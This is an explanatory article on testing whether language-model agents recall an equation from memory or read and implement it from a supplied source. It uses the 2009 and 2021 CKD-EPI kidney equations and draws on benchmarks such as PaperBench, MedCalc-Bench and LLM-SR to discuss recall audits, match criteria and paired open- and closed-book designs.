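# Testing whether a language-model agent remembers an equation or can read and implement it from a source

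## Two ways to arrive at a correct equation

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of text. Training leaves it with a fixed set of numbers, its weights. Its parametric memory is whatever it can produce from those weights alone, with no help from the prompt or from files. Most models can write Newton's law of gravitation or the compound interest formula from memory. But much technical work uses equations that are obscure, recent, or exist in several versions, and then someone usually gives the model a document to work from. A correct equation in a model's code can come from memory or from the document, and the finished code often looks the same in both cases. So evaluators, the people who design and run tests of AI systems, test separately whether a model can remember an equation and whether it can read and implement one from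 a source.

The systems in question are mostly agents, which are language models that can run code, open files and take several steps towards a goal. The model only writes text. A surrounding program, the harness, executes the commands in that text and adds their output to the conversation, and the model continues from there. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly minimal agent, Faraday, which tries to replicate figures from published papers. Its five tools read files, list folders, search files for a string, edit files and run commands on the machine. Faraday stops when it replies without using a tool or when its one-hour limit runs out. The paper is in the agent's working folder, but nothing in this loop forces the agent to open it before writing code.

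The paper in that folder is the source document, the text that the task's designers name as the authority for the equation. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 93 tasks built around published results, in fields from antenna design to computational chemistry. In each task, the agent gets the paper as its source document, along with an addendum on scope and required evidence, an instruction file, the scientific software and an editable starting point for its code. It cannot see the scoring criteria or the experts' own working solution. It can see the numbers printed in the paper, so it knows roughly what results it should get and has to work out how to produce them.

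A source test, or open-book test, gives the agent a document containing the equation and requires the agent to use the equation as written there. A recall test, or closed-book test, requires the agent to use the equation without being given it. The test must also block web access, since an agent with a search engine can find the equation in a document. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, likewise requires the model to answer without tools.

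### From the request to the number

An agent has to complete five steps to get from a request to a number. It has to know the equation or find it. It also has to carry over what each symbol stands for, the symbol's unit, and the conditions under which the equation holds. Then it has to write the code, give it the right inputs, and compute the result.

Extraction means finding the right equation in the source document and copying its symbols, definitions, units and conditions without change. Implementation means turning the extracted equation into code that computes the right values. A recall test replaces extraction with memory but keeps the later steps the same, so a wrong answer may come from a later step rather than from memory. For example, an agent that mishandles exponents will fail a recall test and a source-reading test for the same reason.

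Kidney medicine has a good example, because the same equation is in circulation in two versions. Doctors want to know the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it is awkward, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), a research group, published an estimating equation in 2009. It contained a multiplier for Black patients. In 2021 the group dropped that term, on the ground that race is a social and not a biological category, and fitted the remaining coefficients again to the same data from 8,254 people. Both versions have this form:

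eGFR = A × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^β × c^age × (sex and race multipliers)

Here eGFR is the estimate, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface, and Scr is serum creatinine in mg/dL. Because of the min and max terms, only the exponent α has an effect when Scr is below the threshold κ, and only β has an effect when Scr is above it.

| Coefficient | 2009 version | 2021 version |
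|---|---|---|
| A | 141 | 142 |
| κ (women / men) | 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 0.9 |
| α (women / men) | −0.329 / −0.411 | −0.241 / −0.302 |
| β | −1.209 | −1.200 |
| c, per year of age | 0.993 | 0.9938 |
| Multiplier for women | 1.018 | 1.012 |
| Multiplier for Black patients | 1.159 | none |

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, which is above the threshold κ of 0.9, the ratio Scr/κ is 1.667. Because the ratio is above 1, the min term equals 1 and has no effect.

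- The 2021 version gives 142 × 1.667^−1.200 × 0.9938^60 = 142 × 0.5417 × 0.6886 = 53.0.
- The 2009 version without its race term gives 141 × 1.667^−1.209 × 0.993^60 = 141 × 0.5392 × 0.6561 = 49.9.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the age factor. The small change from 0.993 to 0.9938 compounds to about 5 percent over sixty years. Deleting the race term from the 2009 version does not produce the 2021 version, though the short description "CKD-EPI without race" fits both.

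Suppose a hospital asks an agent for a function that follows the 2021 article. The agent searches the article for "CKD-EPI" and reads that the equation has no race term. It then writes a function with 141, −1.209 and 0.993, which belong to the older version, because those are the numbers its weights produce after that name. The function runs without an error and returns 49.9, a believable value, and the comment at the top may well cite the 2021 article. The older version was in textbooks, online calculators and public code for twelve years before the 2021 version appeared, so a model has probably met it more often in training. The tendency to reproduce the most familiar version of an equation is called the textbook prior. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) lists these two versions among those that models can confuse when they work from memory.

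An agent can also make this mistake after reading the right document. The 2021 article prints the old coefficients in the same table as the new ones, for comparison, and an agent can copy the wrong row. That extraction error would give a slightly different result, because the table gives the old age factor to one more digit, as 0.9929, which makes the man's estimate 49.6.

Either 49.9 or 53.0 can be correct, depending on which document the task names. The review *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a joint task force of two American kidney organisations recommended the 2021 version for all laboratories in the United States. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 version without separate values for Black patients. A grader who takes 53.0 as the reference answer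 and allows a 5 percent tolerance would accept answers from 50.3 to 55.6, and so would narrowly reject the old version's 49.9. The same tolerance would accept the old version's answer for a man of 30, because the two versions differ by less than 4 percent for him.

The other steps have their own ways of going wrong. For the same man, with 53.0 as the right answer:

| Step | In a recall test | In a source test | A possible slip | Result |
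|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know or find the equation | From the weights | From the document | Uses the 2009 version | 49.9 |
| Carry over its definitions | From the weights | From the document | Takes the women's κ, 0.7 | 39.2 |
| Write the code | Same task | Same task | Swaps min and max | 83.8 |
| Feed in the inputs | Same task | Same task | Enters creatinine in µmol/L (133) | 0.2 |
| Compute | Same task | Same task | Rounds 0.9938 to 0.99 first | 42.1 |

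Anyone would question a result of 0.2. Swapping min and max is a worse error in practice because it gives 83.8, an ordinary value for a 60-year-old man, when the correct result is below 60, the threshold under which doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease. Only the top two rows differ between the tests, and those are the rows an evaluator wants to tell apart.

### Why one score cannot stand in for the other

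A model's training data ends at its knowledge cutoff, which for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 1 December 2025. An equation that first appeared in a March 2026 paper is therefore not in the model's weights, and the model's score on recalling older equations does not show how well it could implement the new one if given the paper. Conversely, an agent that follows any document faithfully may still be of little help when nobody has found the right document for it, or when it has to notice that a familiar equation applies.

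A model that is better at one of these abilities is often not better at the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored fifteen models of that year on recall, using short factual questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and separately on grounding, meaning whether a long answer keeps to a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1 percent on recall and 36.2 percent on grounding, while the smaller GPT-5 mini scored 16.0 and 58.3. Between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, recall rose from 63.2 to 76.4 percent, but grounding fell from 74.2 to 69.0. None of the questions required an agent to code an equation. The designers also chose recall questions that were hard, so it makes little sense to compare a model's recall score with its grounding score. It is still useful to compare how the models rank on each test, since someone who chose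 o3 over GPT-5 mini for its higher recall score would get a model that scored 22 points lower on grounding.

Training that makes a model better at using sources may even make it worse at remembering. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) further trained models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology, with eight documents in front of every question. Depending on the run, none, four or all eight documents came from the question's own field. Models trained with more relevant documents later did better when helpful documents were present and worse when there were none. The proposed explanation is that when the information is already on the page, a model can reduce its training error by using the page, so training does less to store the information in its weights. In a second experiment, the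 researchers trained small models from scratch on long books, varying how much text the model could see at once. Scores on closed-book questions peaked when that amount was about 2,048 tokens (word fragments) and declined beyond it. The largest of these models had only 750 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and it is unclear how far the effect applies to the models that power today's agents.

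### What is at stake in paper replication

The distinction matters beyond medical calculators because AI companies and outside researchers use paper replication to judge how far AI can do research unaided. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers, each with clarifications from its authors, and barred them from using the authors' code. They proposed the benchmark as a measure of autonomy for the safety frameworks in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set out which model abilities call for which precautions. The best agent then scored 21.0 percent. On the broader set of tasks that Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra earned 59 percent of the available credit on average and fully reproduced 13 of the 93 results. Wu and colleagues regard reproduction as a checkpoint that an AI system should pass before anyone trusts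 it with discovery, since the answer is known but the agent must work out how to reach it from an incomplete description.

That reasoning works best if the agent rebuilds the method from the description. If it already learned the method in training, a high score is weaker evidence of how it would do on next year's papers, which are the ones that matter for forecasting AI research. Falck and colleagues concede that some of the papers in their test were certainly in the models' training data. They think the test is still valid because it is meant to measure the day-to-day work behind a published figure, and no model was trained on a record of that work. This is a fair reply for running experiments under a time limit, but a weaker one for equations. The central equation of a famous paper also appears in textbooks and public code, and Falck and colleagues deliberately chose well-known papers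 so that human experts could grade the attempts more easily.

They did take some steps against the problem. In a small trial of eight full-scale replications, three of the papers had come out after the knowledge cutoffs of the models involved. For another set of tasks, they rewrote the papers, changing the text, caption and target figure together. One of these tasks started from the paper that introduced Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. A figure in the original paper shows that training can become unstable without a certain correction step. In one rewritten version the step makes no difference, so the result an agent remembers from the original is wrong for that version.

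## Measuring what a model can recall without a source

An evaluator who builds a recall test has to decide how much the prompt may reveal, how many attempts the model gets, and what counts as the same equation. Each choice can greatly change the score.

### What the prompt reveals

A prompt can name the equation, or it can describe a quantity and leave the model to come up with an equation for it. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, ask by name for 77 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, in seven programming languages. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, describe the target quantity instead. Their prompt gives the scientific field, the target's name, symbol and unit, and the same details plus a typical range for every input. It contains no data,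 citation or text from a paper. The model has to reply with a single Python function and should use the most commonly cited form of the equation if several are standard.

A description is closer to the position of an agent that has to notice for itself which equation applies, but it still reveals a lot. For example, a prompt that asks for the period of a pendulum in seconds, given its length in metres and the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared, gives the model a hint that the pendulum's mass does not matter, which is part of the physics.

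The form of the request also affects the result. The fifteen models that Maveli and colleagues tested, all small by current standards, produced correct programs 41.2 percent of the time. For the same model and algorithm, the success rate fell by more than ten percentage points when the program had to accept a network as a matrix instead of a list of links. So a model that fails a recall test under one wording may still pass under another.

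A model's output is also partly random, so it may write different formulas in response to the same prompt. Suppose a model writes the right formula in 30 percent of its attempts. If it gets five attempts and needs only one success, it passes 83 percent of the time. If it needs three successes, as Huang and colleagues require, it passes 16 percent of the time. Requiring three makes sense for someone who will run an agent once and rely on the answer. Accepting one makes more sense for someone worried about contamination, the presence of a test's papers, code or answers in the training data, because even a rare success suggests that the model can produce the formula without a source.

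### What counts as a match

An evaluator can compare the model's equation with the reference answer in three ways. A text match requires the same characters, or nearly the same. A structural match requires the same variables, terms, exponents and type of function, but usually ignores the numerical coefficients. A behavioural match requires the same outputs on a set of test inputs, within a tolerance. The pendulum formula T = 2π√(L/g) is enough to make them disagree:

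| What the model writes | Text | Structure | Period at 1 metre | Behaviour, within 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `2*pi*sqrt(L/g)` (reference) | – | – | 2.006 s | – |
| `6.2832*(L/g)**0.5` | Differs | Matches | 2.006 s | Matches |
| `3*pi*sqrt(L/g)` | One character off | Matches | 3.009 s | Differs |
| `2*pi*sqrt(L/g)*(1+a**2/16)` | Differs | Differs | 2.011 s | Matches |

The formula in the last row includes a correction for the width of the swing, a, which is 0.2 radians here. At 1 radian the correction adds 6 percent and the behavioural match fails, so the result of a behavioural test depends on the inputs chosen.

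These disagreements are common in practice. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for training code that a model reproduces in a different form. They gave the model the opening line of a function from its training data and some of the preceding code, and let it write the rest. Coding agents then ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs and compared the results. With OLMo-3-32B, an open model, a text comparison missed 92.2 percent of the functions that behaved like the original, and 66.9 percent of the functions that matched in text did not behave like the original.

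Equations show the same split between structure and behaviour, because a flexible formula can follow the data closely without being the equation that produced them. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) scored formulas that several methods had fitted to data. One method, LaSR, used GPT-4o-mini to help search for formulas. On 111 physics equations, its formulas stayed within 10 percent of the right value at every test point for about half of the equations, but had the right structure for only 6.3 percent.

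A behavioural test can also be too strict. In one of Maveli and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini's program found all the right links in a network but failed because it did not sort them and the grader required identical output. Structural matching avoids this problem but needs a judge that can recognise the same algebra in different code. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which agreed with the majority of five human experts on 89 percent of 135 test cases, about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

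### An audit of 118 published formulas

Huang and colleagues used this set-up to test how many formulas from scientific research current models can recall. They assembled 118 problems from six disciplines, each with a public dataset and at least one published formula. The reference answer was the published formula that fitted the data best. Fourteen models each wrote five programs per problem, and a formula counted as recalled if at least three of the five programs had its structure.

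| Model | Formulas recalled |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.1% |
| GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.7% |
| GPT-6, Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K3 | 28.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3% |

All fourteen models recalled the same 11 formulas. These include the Gutenberg–Richter law for how often earthquakes of each size occur, the Beer–Lambert law for the absorption of light, and the gravity model of trade between countries. No model recalled any of 46 others, and only some models recalled each of the remaining 61. Recall was highest in ecology and hydrology, at 44.5 percent on average, and lowest in materials and engineering, at 21.1 percent.

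A newer model does not necessarily recall this kind of material better. GPT-6 recalled one formula fewer than GPT-5.5, although it was better at finding laws from data in the same study. Apart from the old GPT-4o-mini and the new Claude Opus 5.5, the models scored within ten points of one another.

To check the method, Huang and colleagues gave ten OpenAI models the same kind of prompt for the formulas in AI Feynman, a collection of textbook physics equations. On average, these models recalled 58.8 percent of the textbook formulas and 28.3 percent of the research formulas. For GPT-6, the figures were 76.0 and 33.9 percent. The audit can therefore detect recall when models remember many of the formulas, and the low scores on research formulas are probably not just due to overly strict grading.

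The audit may understate what the models can recall, because the prompt asks for the most commonly cited form of an equation but the reference answer is the form that fits the data best. A model that writes the famous formula where a lesser-known one fits better gets no credit, even if it could have written both. Huang and colleagues partly checked for this by also accepting any other published formula that accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation in the data. Overall recall rose by only half a percentage point, but famous formulas below that threshold still received no credit.

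On the other hand, the judge ignored coefficients, so a program with the right terms and the wrong numbers counted as a success even though it would be useless for calculation. The 44.1 percent therefore measures how often Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the form of a formula. The rate at which it could write a working version from memory is presumably lower.

### Reciting equations that the data should reveal

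Recall can also distort tests of other abilities. In symbolic regression, a program has to find a formula that fits a table of measurements. Researchers long tested such programs on equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. Conventional search programs have no stored knowledge of physics, so using famous equations did no harm. But a language model that also gets a description of the variables can recall the formula without using the measurements.

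Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, presented early evidence that this was happening. They measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about a text. For an equation of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and a perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Given a description of the problem, Mixtral-8x7B had a clearly lower perplexity on the Feynman equations than on three that the researchers had designed themselves. One of those described an oscillator with velocity v and position x:

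dv/dt = F sin(ωx) − αv³ − βx³ − γxv − x cos(x)

They also tracked the error over repeated rounds in which GPT-3.5 proposed formulas, a fitting program set the coefficients, and the best attempts went back into the prompt. On the Feynman problems, the error became very small within twenty rounds, often in the first, but it fell much more slowly on the new problems. For the Feynman problem about the brightness where two light waves overlap, the model immediately wrote a formula containing √(I₁I₂) cos δ, the distinctive term of the textbook equation.

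Both comparisons suggest recitation, but neither isolates it. The oscillator equation is deliberately unusual, so it would be hard for a model to predict even if the model had no memory of the Feynman equations. Shojaee and colleagues partly addressed this objection in their 2025 benchmark by solving the Feynman equations for a different variable, as one might turn the pendulum formula into g = 4π²L/T². The physics stays the same, and they kept the new equations about as complex as the old ones. Averaged over all the methods and models, success was considerably lower on the rearranged equations than on originals of equal complexity. The best combination of method and model found the right structure for only 31.5 percent of the rearranged equations.

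The researchers also included a condition with no data, which in effect tests recall. GPT-4o-mini found the right structure for 7.2 percent of the rearranged equations. This figure is low partly because the researchers had already removed problems from the benchmark that a model could solve without data.

A more recent experiment, reported in *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026), changed only the labels. It used ODEBench, a set of 63 systems of differential equations from physics, biology and other fields. Qwen3-32B proposed equations over 100 rounds and was given the best equation so far and its error each time. With the original descriptions and variable names, the model recovered 17 of the 63 systems exactly. When the researchers removed the system names and replaced the variables with x₀, x₁ and so on, it recovered only 2 from the same measurements.

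This is the cleanest of the three experiments, since removing the variable labels would not affect a method that worked from the numbers alone. But it takes away legitimate knowledge as well as the cue for a memorised equation. A competent biologist, for instance, would expect a variable labelled "predator population" to increase when prey is plentiful. The experiment therefore does not prove that all 15 lost systems came from verbatim memory.

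### How recall goes wrong

When a model fails to recall an equation, it usually produces a formula that looks reasonable. For example, it may give the wrong version of an equation, such as the 2009 kidney equation instead of the 2021 one. Krohn-Grimberghe's list for medical calculators contains several more examples. A wrong version is hard to spot because it is a real equation, and a structural comparison may miss it if the two versions differ only in their coefficients.

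An error in a coefficient or exponent can affect the result more than its size suggests. Biologists often describe an animal's metabolic rate as proportional to its body mass to the power 3/4, though some have argued for 2/3. Between a mouse and an animal a thousand times heavier, metabolic rate increases 178-fold with an exponent of 3/4 and 100-fold with 2/3. A structural judge that treats exponents as part of the form will detect this difference, but it will accept a wrong coefficient, such as the 3π in the pendulum table.

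Models can also drop a term, typically a correction that introductory texts leave out. For example, the standard textbook formula for a pendulum's period omits the correction for swing width. It is accurate for small swings but wrong for wide ones, so a grader who tests only small swings won't detect the missing term, even if the task involves wide ones.

Errors caused by mismatched conventions are easy to attribute to the wrong source, as the Beer–Lambert law illustrates. Chemists often write the transmitted light as I₀ × 10^(−εcl), while physicists tend to use a power of e and a correspondingly larger coefficient. If the code uses e with the chemists' coefficient, then at εcl = 1 it calculates that 37 percent of the light gets through instead of the correct 10 percent. All fourteen models in the audit recalled this law, but the judge accepted coefficients on any scale, so the result does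 not show whether the models would have matched the convention to the data.

Sometimes the reference answer uses an unexpected convention. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, asked four models for physical constants, including the Sackur–Tetrode constant, which appears in the formula for the entropy of a gas. Its value depends on which of two standard pressures is used. The researchers at first marked models wrong for giving the modern value because their reference used the older one. They had a bigger problem with band gaps, a property of semiconductors. Of 116 apparent errors, 107 were correct experimental values that the checker had compared with theoretical ones.

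Finally, a model may make up an answer. Polat and colleagues asked four models for the molecular formulas of compounds. Together, the models made no errors on the best-known compounds, but 58 percent of the formulas they gave for the most recent ones were wrong. Across all compounds, GPT-5.5 was wrong 1 percent of the time and Qwen3-235B 46 percent. Molecular formulas are simpler than equations, but the effect of rarity fits the audit, where models did better on textbook equations than on research formulas.

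Asking a model the same question several times helps to expose invented answers. Checking whether eight answers disagreed caught 86 percent of the wrong formulas for the rarer compounds. Disagreement doesn't show which formula is right, though, and a model that has firmly memorised the wrong version of an equation may well repeat it every time.

### Recalling, deriving and inferring

A correct equation in a closed-book test may not have come from memory. A student who has forgotten the formula for a pendulum's period can work it out. A length and an acceleration combine into a time only as √(L/g), so the period must be some number times that. To find that the number is 2π, the student has to solve the equation of motion. Another student might time pendulums of several lengths and notice that one four times as long takes twice as long to swing. Recalling an equation, deriving it from principles,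 and inferring it from data are three different abilities.

A recall test rules out inference from data by withholding the data, but ruling out derivation is harder. The audit gave models the units of every variable and ignored coefficients, so a model could have derived a formula like the pendulum's by matching units and passed without remembering it. This seems unlikely to work for most of the research formulas, which have more variables and are often based on fitted curves.

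Forbidding a model to reason before it answers leaves little room for a written derivation, but it can also reduce how much the model recalls. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) uses this restriction to study factual recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared models with reasoning switched on and off, using mostly simple factual questions that leave nothing to derive. The models answered more questions correctly with reasoning on, and in some cases nearly twice as many when they had up to 100 attempts.

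Gekhman and colleagues traced part of the gain from reasoning to the extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent. Most of the rest of the gain came from related facts that the model wrote down while reasoning. So a recall test without reasoning will miss some of what a model can remember, and a test with reasoning may count derived answers as recalled ones. Evaluators should run both if possible.

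Another approach is to look for details that nobody could derive, such as the age factor of 0.9938 in the 2021 kidney equation, which came from fitting data. A model that writes that number without data or a document has almost certainly remembered it, so when a formula is empirical, it is worth grading the coefficients as well as the structure.

A comparison model gives stronger evidence, if one is available. Meeus and colleagues compared each model with an earlier or similar version that had trained on less or none of the code. They counted a function as functionally memorised only if the trained model reproduced its behaviour, the generated text clearly differed from the original, and the comparison model failed to reproduce the behaviour. In one case, the original function contained hard-coded values for particular cities. The trained model's version agreed with it on 80 percent of the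 inputs, and the comparison model's version agreed on none. For OLMo-3-32B, between 1.0 and 3.4 percent of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the programming language.

The model sometimes succeeded even before the extra training, on up to 6.3 percent of the functions written in C. Without this comparison, the researchers would have counted many ordinary solutions as memorised. The control is imperfect because the extra training may also have made the model a better programmer. Outsiders also rarely have access to the earlier versions of commercial models that the comparison requires.

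An easier control is to compare equations published before and after a model's knowledge cutoff. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 classical laws and 24 relations from papers published after the models' cutoffs. Given a description but no data, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.639 for prediction on the classical laws and 0.319 on the new relations, where 1 is perfect. It cannot have learned the new relations from those papers, so its score on them roughly indicates how well it can do with general knowledge, derivation and guesswork. The new relations may also be harder, so the gap of 0.32 can't be attributed to memory alone.

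Most of that gap disappeared once GPT-6 Astra had data. Its scores were 0.999 and 0.912 with four observations chosen by the researchers, and 0.999 and 0.998 when it chose its own experiments. Huang and colleagues found something similar in a second experiment, in which agents could query a simulator whose hidden law was a published formula with extra terms. The agents recovered the published part 92 percent of the time for the 11 formulas that every model had recalled, and still did so 61 percent of the time for the 46 that no model had recalled. They found the complete law, including the added terms, in 12 to 13 percent of cases, whether or not the models had recalled the published formula.

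## Giving and withholding the equation

A model may remember an equation but still fail a recall test because it makes a mistake in a later step. To check for this, evaluators can run the same tasks twice, once without the equation and once with it. This paired design keeps the model, tools, time limit and grading the same, so any change in the score beyond chance comes from supplying the equation.

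Each task then has one of four outcomes:

| | Correct with the equation | Wrong with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without it | The model did not need the equation | Chance, or the added text misled the model |
| Wrong without it | The missing equation was probably the obstacle | A later step failed, or the reference answer is wrong |

The two conditions can also use different tasks. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator of medical calculation tasks that randomly includes the rule in some prompts and omits it from others. This is fair on average, but one condition may get easier tasks by chance, and nobody can tell which failed tasks the agent would have solved with the rule.

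### Fifty-five medical calculators

Much of the evidence comes from *MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which covers 55 calculators that are popular on MDCalc, a website for doctors. Thirty-six are equations, such as estimates of kidney function, and 19 are scoring rules that add up points for factors such as age and symptoms. Each task consists of a patient note, about 530 words long on average, and a question asking for one value. The model has to know the equation or rule, find the patient's values in the note, and do the arithmetic. Most equation answers can be off by up to 5 percent, but scores and dates must match exactly.

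Khandekar and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort wrong answers into four types: a wrong equation or rule, wrong patient values, wrong arithmetic, and anything else. If an answer contained several errors, only the earliest counted. GPT-4 classified the error correctly in 89 percent of the 200 cases that the researchers checked by hand.

They did not supply the equation by itself, but in one condition the prompt contained a worked example of the same calculator for another patient, which gives much of the equation or rule away. The example raised GPT-4's accuracy from 38 to 51 percent:

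| GPT-4's answers | No example | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong equation or rule | 35% | 20% |
| Wrong patient values | 19% | 13% |
| Wrong arithmetic | 8% | 16% |
| Correct | 38% | 51% |

Arithmetic errors doubled when the model was given a worked example, probably because of how errors are counted. An example is unlikely to make a model worse at arithmetic, but arithmetic errors go unrecorded in answers that start from the wrong rule and are counted once the model has the right one. The share of knowledge errors on a recall test therefore overstates how many answers the equation would correct, because some of them would still contain later errors.

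The benefit also varied greatly between kinds of calculator. GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 71 to 78 percent on physical measurements, such as a standard correction for heart rate, but from 28 to 53 percent on diagnostic rules. GPT-4 apparently knew most of the physical formulas already.

### The study of March 2026

Krohn-Grimberghe supplied the equations directly. He used MedCalc-Bench Verified, a later version with corrected answers and 1,100 test tasks, 20 for each calculator. The baseline prompt contained the patient note and the question. The open-book prompt added the calculator's formula or scoring table, the definitions of its inputs, and their expected units. A third prompt also explained how to work through the note, for example which hospital visit to take values from.

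He tested two mid-range models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He ran GLM-4.6V on all 1,100 tasks and GLM-4.7 on a sample of 275, five from each of the 55 calculators.

| Prompt | GLM-4.6V | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 571 of 1,100 (51.9%) | 99 of 275 (36.0%) |
| With specification | 896 of 1,100 (81.5%) | 235 of 275 (85.5%) |
| With specification and guidance | 902 of 1,100 (82.0%) | 231 of 275 (84.0%) |

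The extra guidance made almost no difference, so the specification accounts for nearly all of the gain. GLM-4.6V solved a net 325 more tasks with the specification. Based on the totals alone, between 325 and 529 tasks could have gone from wrong to right, and up to 204 from right to wrong.

Giving the specification also changed the kinds of errors. In the baseline, the three main kinds Krohn-Grimberghe describes were arithmetic mistakes, values from the wrong hospital visit, and use of a different version of the formula than the benchmark expected. With the specification, formula errors nearly disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were misread patient values and arithmetic mistakes. He gives no counts for these categories, so it is unclear how much each one shrank.

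Two examples show errors that the specification could not fix. In one note, a man's creatinine was 1.0 at an outpatient visit and 2.0 when he arrived at the emergency department six days later. The benchmark's answer uses the emergency value, but GLM-4.7 used the outpatient one. The formula divides by creatinine, so this doubled the estimated kidney function from about 30 to 61 millilitres per minute. In another case, GLM-4.7 calculated 0.9938 to the power 53 without tools and got 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. This error is below 1 percent, so it would cause a failure only in combination with other errors.

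To see how many of the remaining failures were the model's fault, Krohn-Grimberghe gave the 198 tasks GLM-4.6V had failed under the third prompt to GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model with search and other tools. It solved 140. He attributed 19 of the other 58 failures to faulty reference answers or grading, called 10 ambiguous, and counted 29 as likely model errors. If GPT-5.2-Thinking would also have solved every task GLM-4.6V solved, which he assumed but did not test, its score would be at least 94.7 percent.

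He concludes that the benchmark mostly tests memory for formulas and arithmetic, and proposes giving models the specification by default. He argues that doctors don't need to know long scoring rules by heart, but that a doctor who takes the wrong laboratory value from a chart is dangerous. This is a good argument for providing the specification when evaluating a hospital tool that always has the right calculator available, but the baseline score is still useful for an agent that may have to work without one.

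### Is recall worth 30 points?

Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling the formula, 5 to 13 to arithmetic, and 3 to 5 to reading the patient's values. The 30 points are the difference between GLM-4.6V's scores with and without the specification. This difference measures how much the specification helped that model, but not how often the model forgot the formula.

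Let r be the probability that a model recalls the right equation, and s the probability that it gets all the later steps right. If the two are independent, and a supplied equation is always the right one, then

score without the equation = r × s

score with the equation = s

so r is the ratio of the two scores, and the difference between them is s × (1 − r). For GLM-4.6V, r = 51.9 / 81.5 = 0.64. On these assumptions the model recalled the equation about 64 percent of the time and failed to recall it 36 percent of the time. The difference is smaller than 36 points because the model would have got some of the forgotten cases wrong anyway.

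The same memory can therefore produce very different gaps:

| Later steps succeed | Without the equation | With the equation | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 50% | 18 points | 0.64 |
| 81.5% | 52% | 81.5% | 30 points | 0.64 |
| 100% | 64% | 100% | 36 points | 0.64 |

If a model is poor at arithmetic, the difference between its scores with and without the equation will make its recall problem seem small. The ratio of the two scores is therefore better for comparing what two models remember, but the difference is more useful for deciding whether to supply a specification, because it predicts the improvement.

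The 30-point figure also comes from only one model. GLM-4.7 gained 49.5 points, and its ratio is 0.42. With 275 tasks, the difference is too large to be due to chance. Stronger models may have less to gain. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) includes a comparison table that lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 86.2 percent with a Python tool, apparently without the specifications. If so, supplying them could add at most 14 points.

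The independence assumption is probably false, because obscure scoring rules with twenty inputs are hard both to remember and to apply. If the equations a model remembers tend to be the easy ones, its later steps succeed more often on those than on the whole set, and the ratio overstates recall. For instance, if GLM-4.6V got the later steps right in 90 percent of the cases where it remembered the equation, r would be 51.9 / 90, or 0.58. However, r cannot be much below 0.52, because the model answered 51.9 percent of the tasks correctly without the specification, and lucky guesses are rare in calculations like these.

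Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a Python function for each of the 55 calculators, first from memory and then from rules retrieved from the web. In the second condition, it could also repair its code after trial runs. They tested both sets of functions with the correct patient values, and again with values that a small model, Qwen3-8B, had extracted from the notes.

| Functions written by GPT-5.5 | Correct values supplied | Values read from the notes |
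|---|---|---|
| From memory | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| From retrieved rules, with repair | 94.9% | 86.7% |
| Difference | 20.5 points | 13.5 points |
| Ratio | 0.78 | 0.84 |

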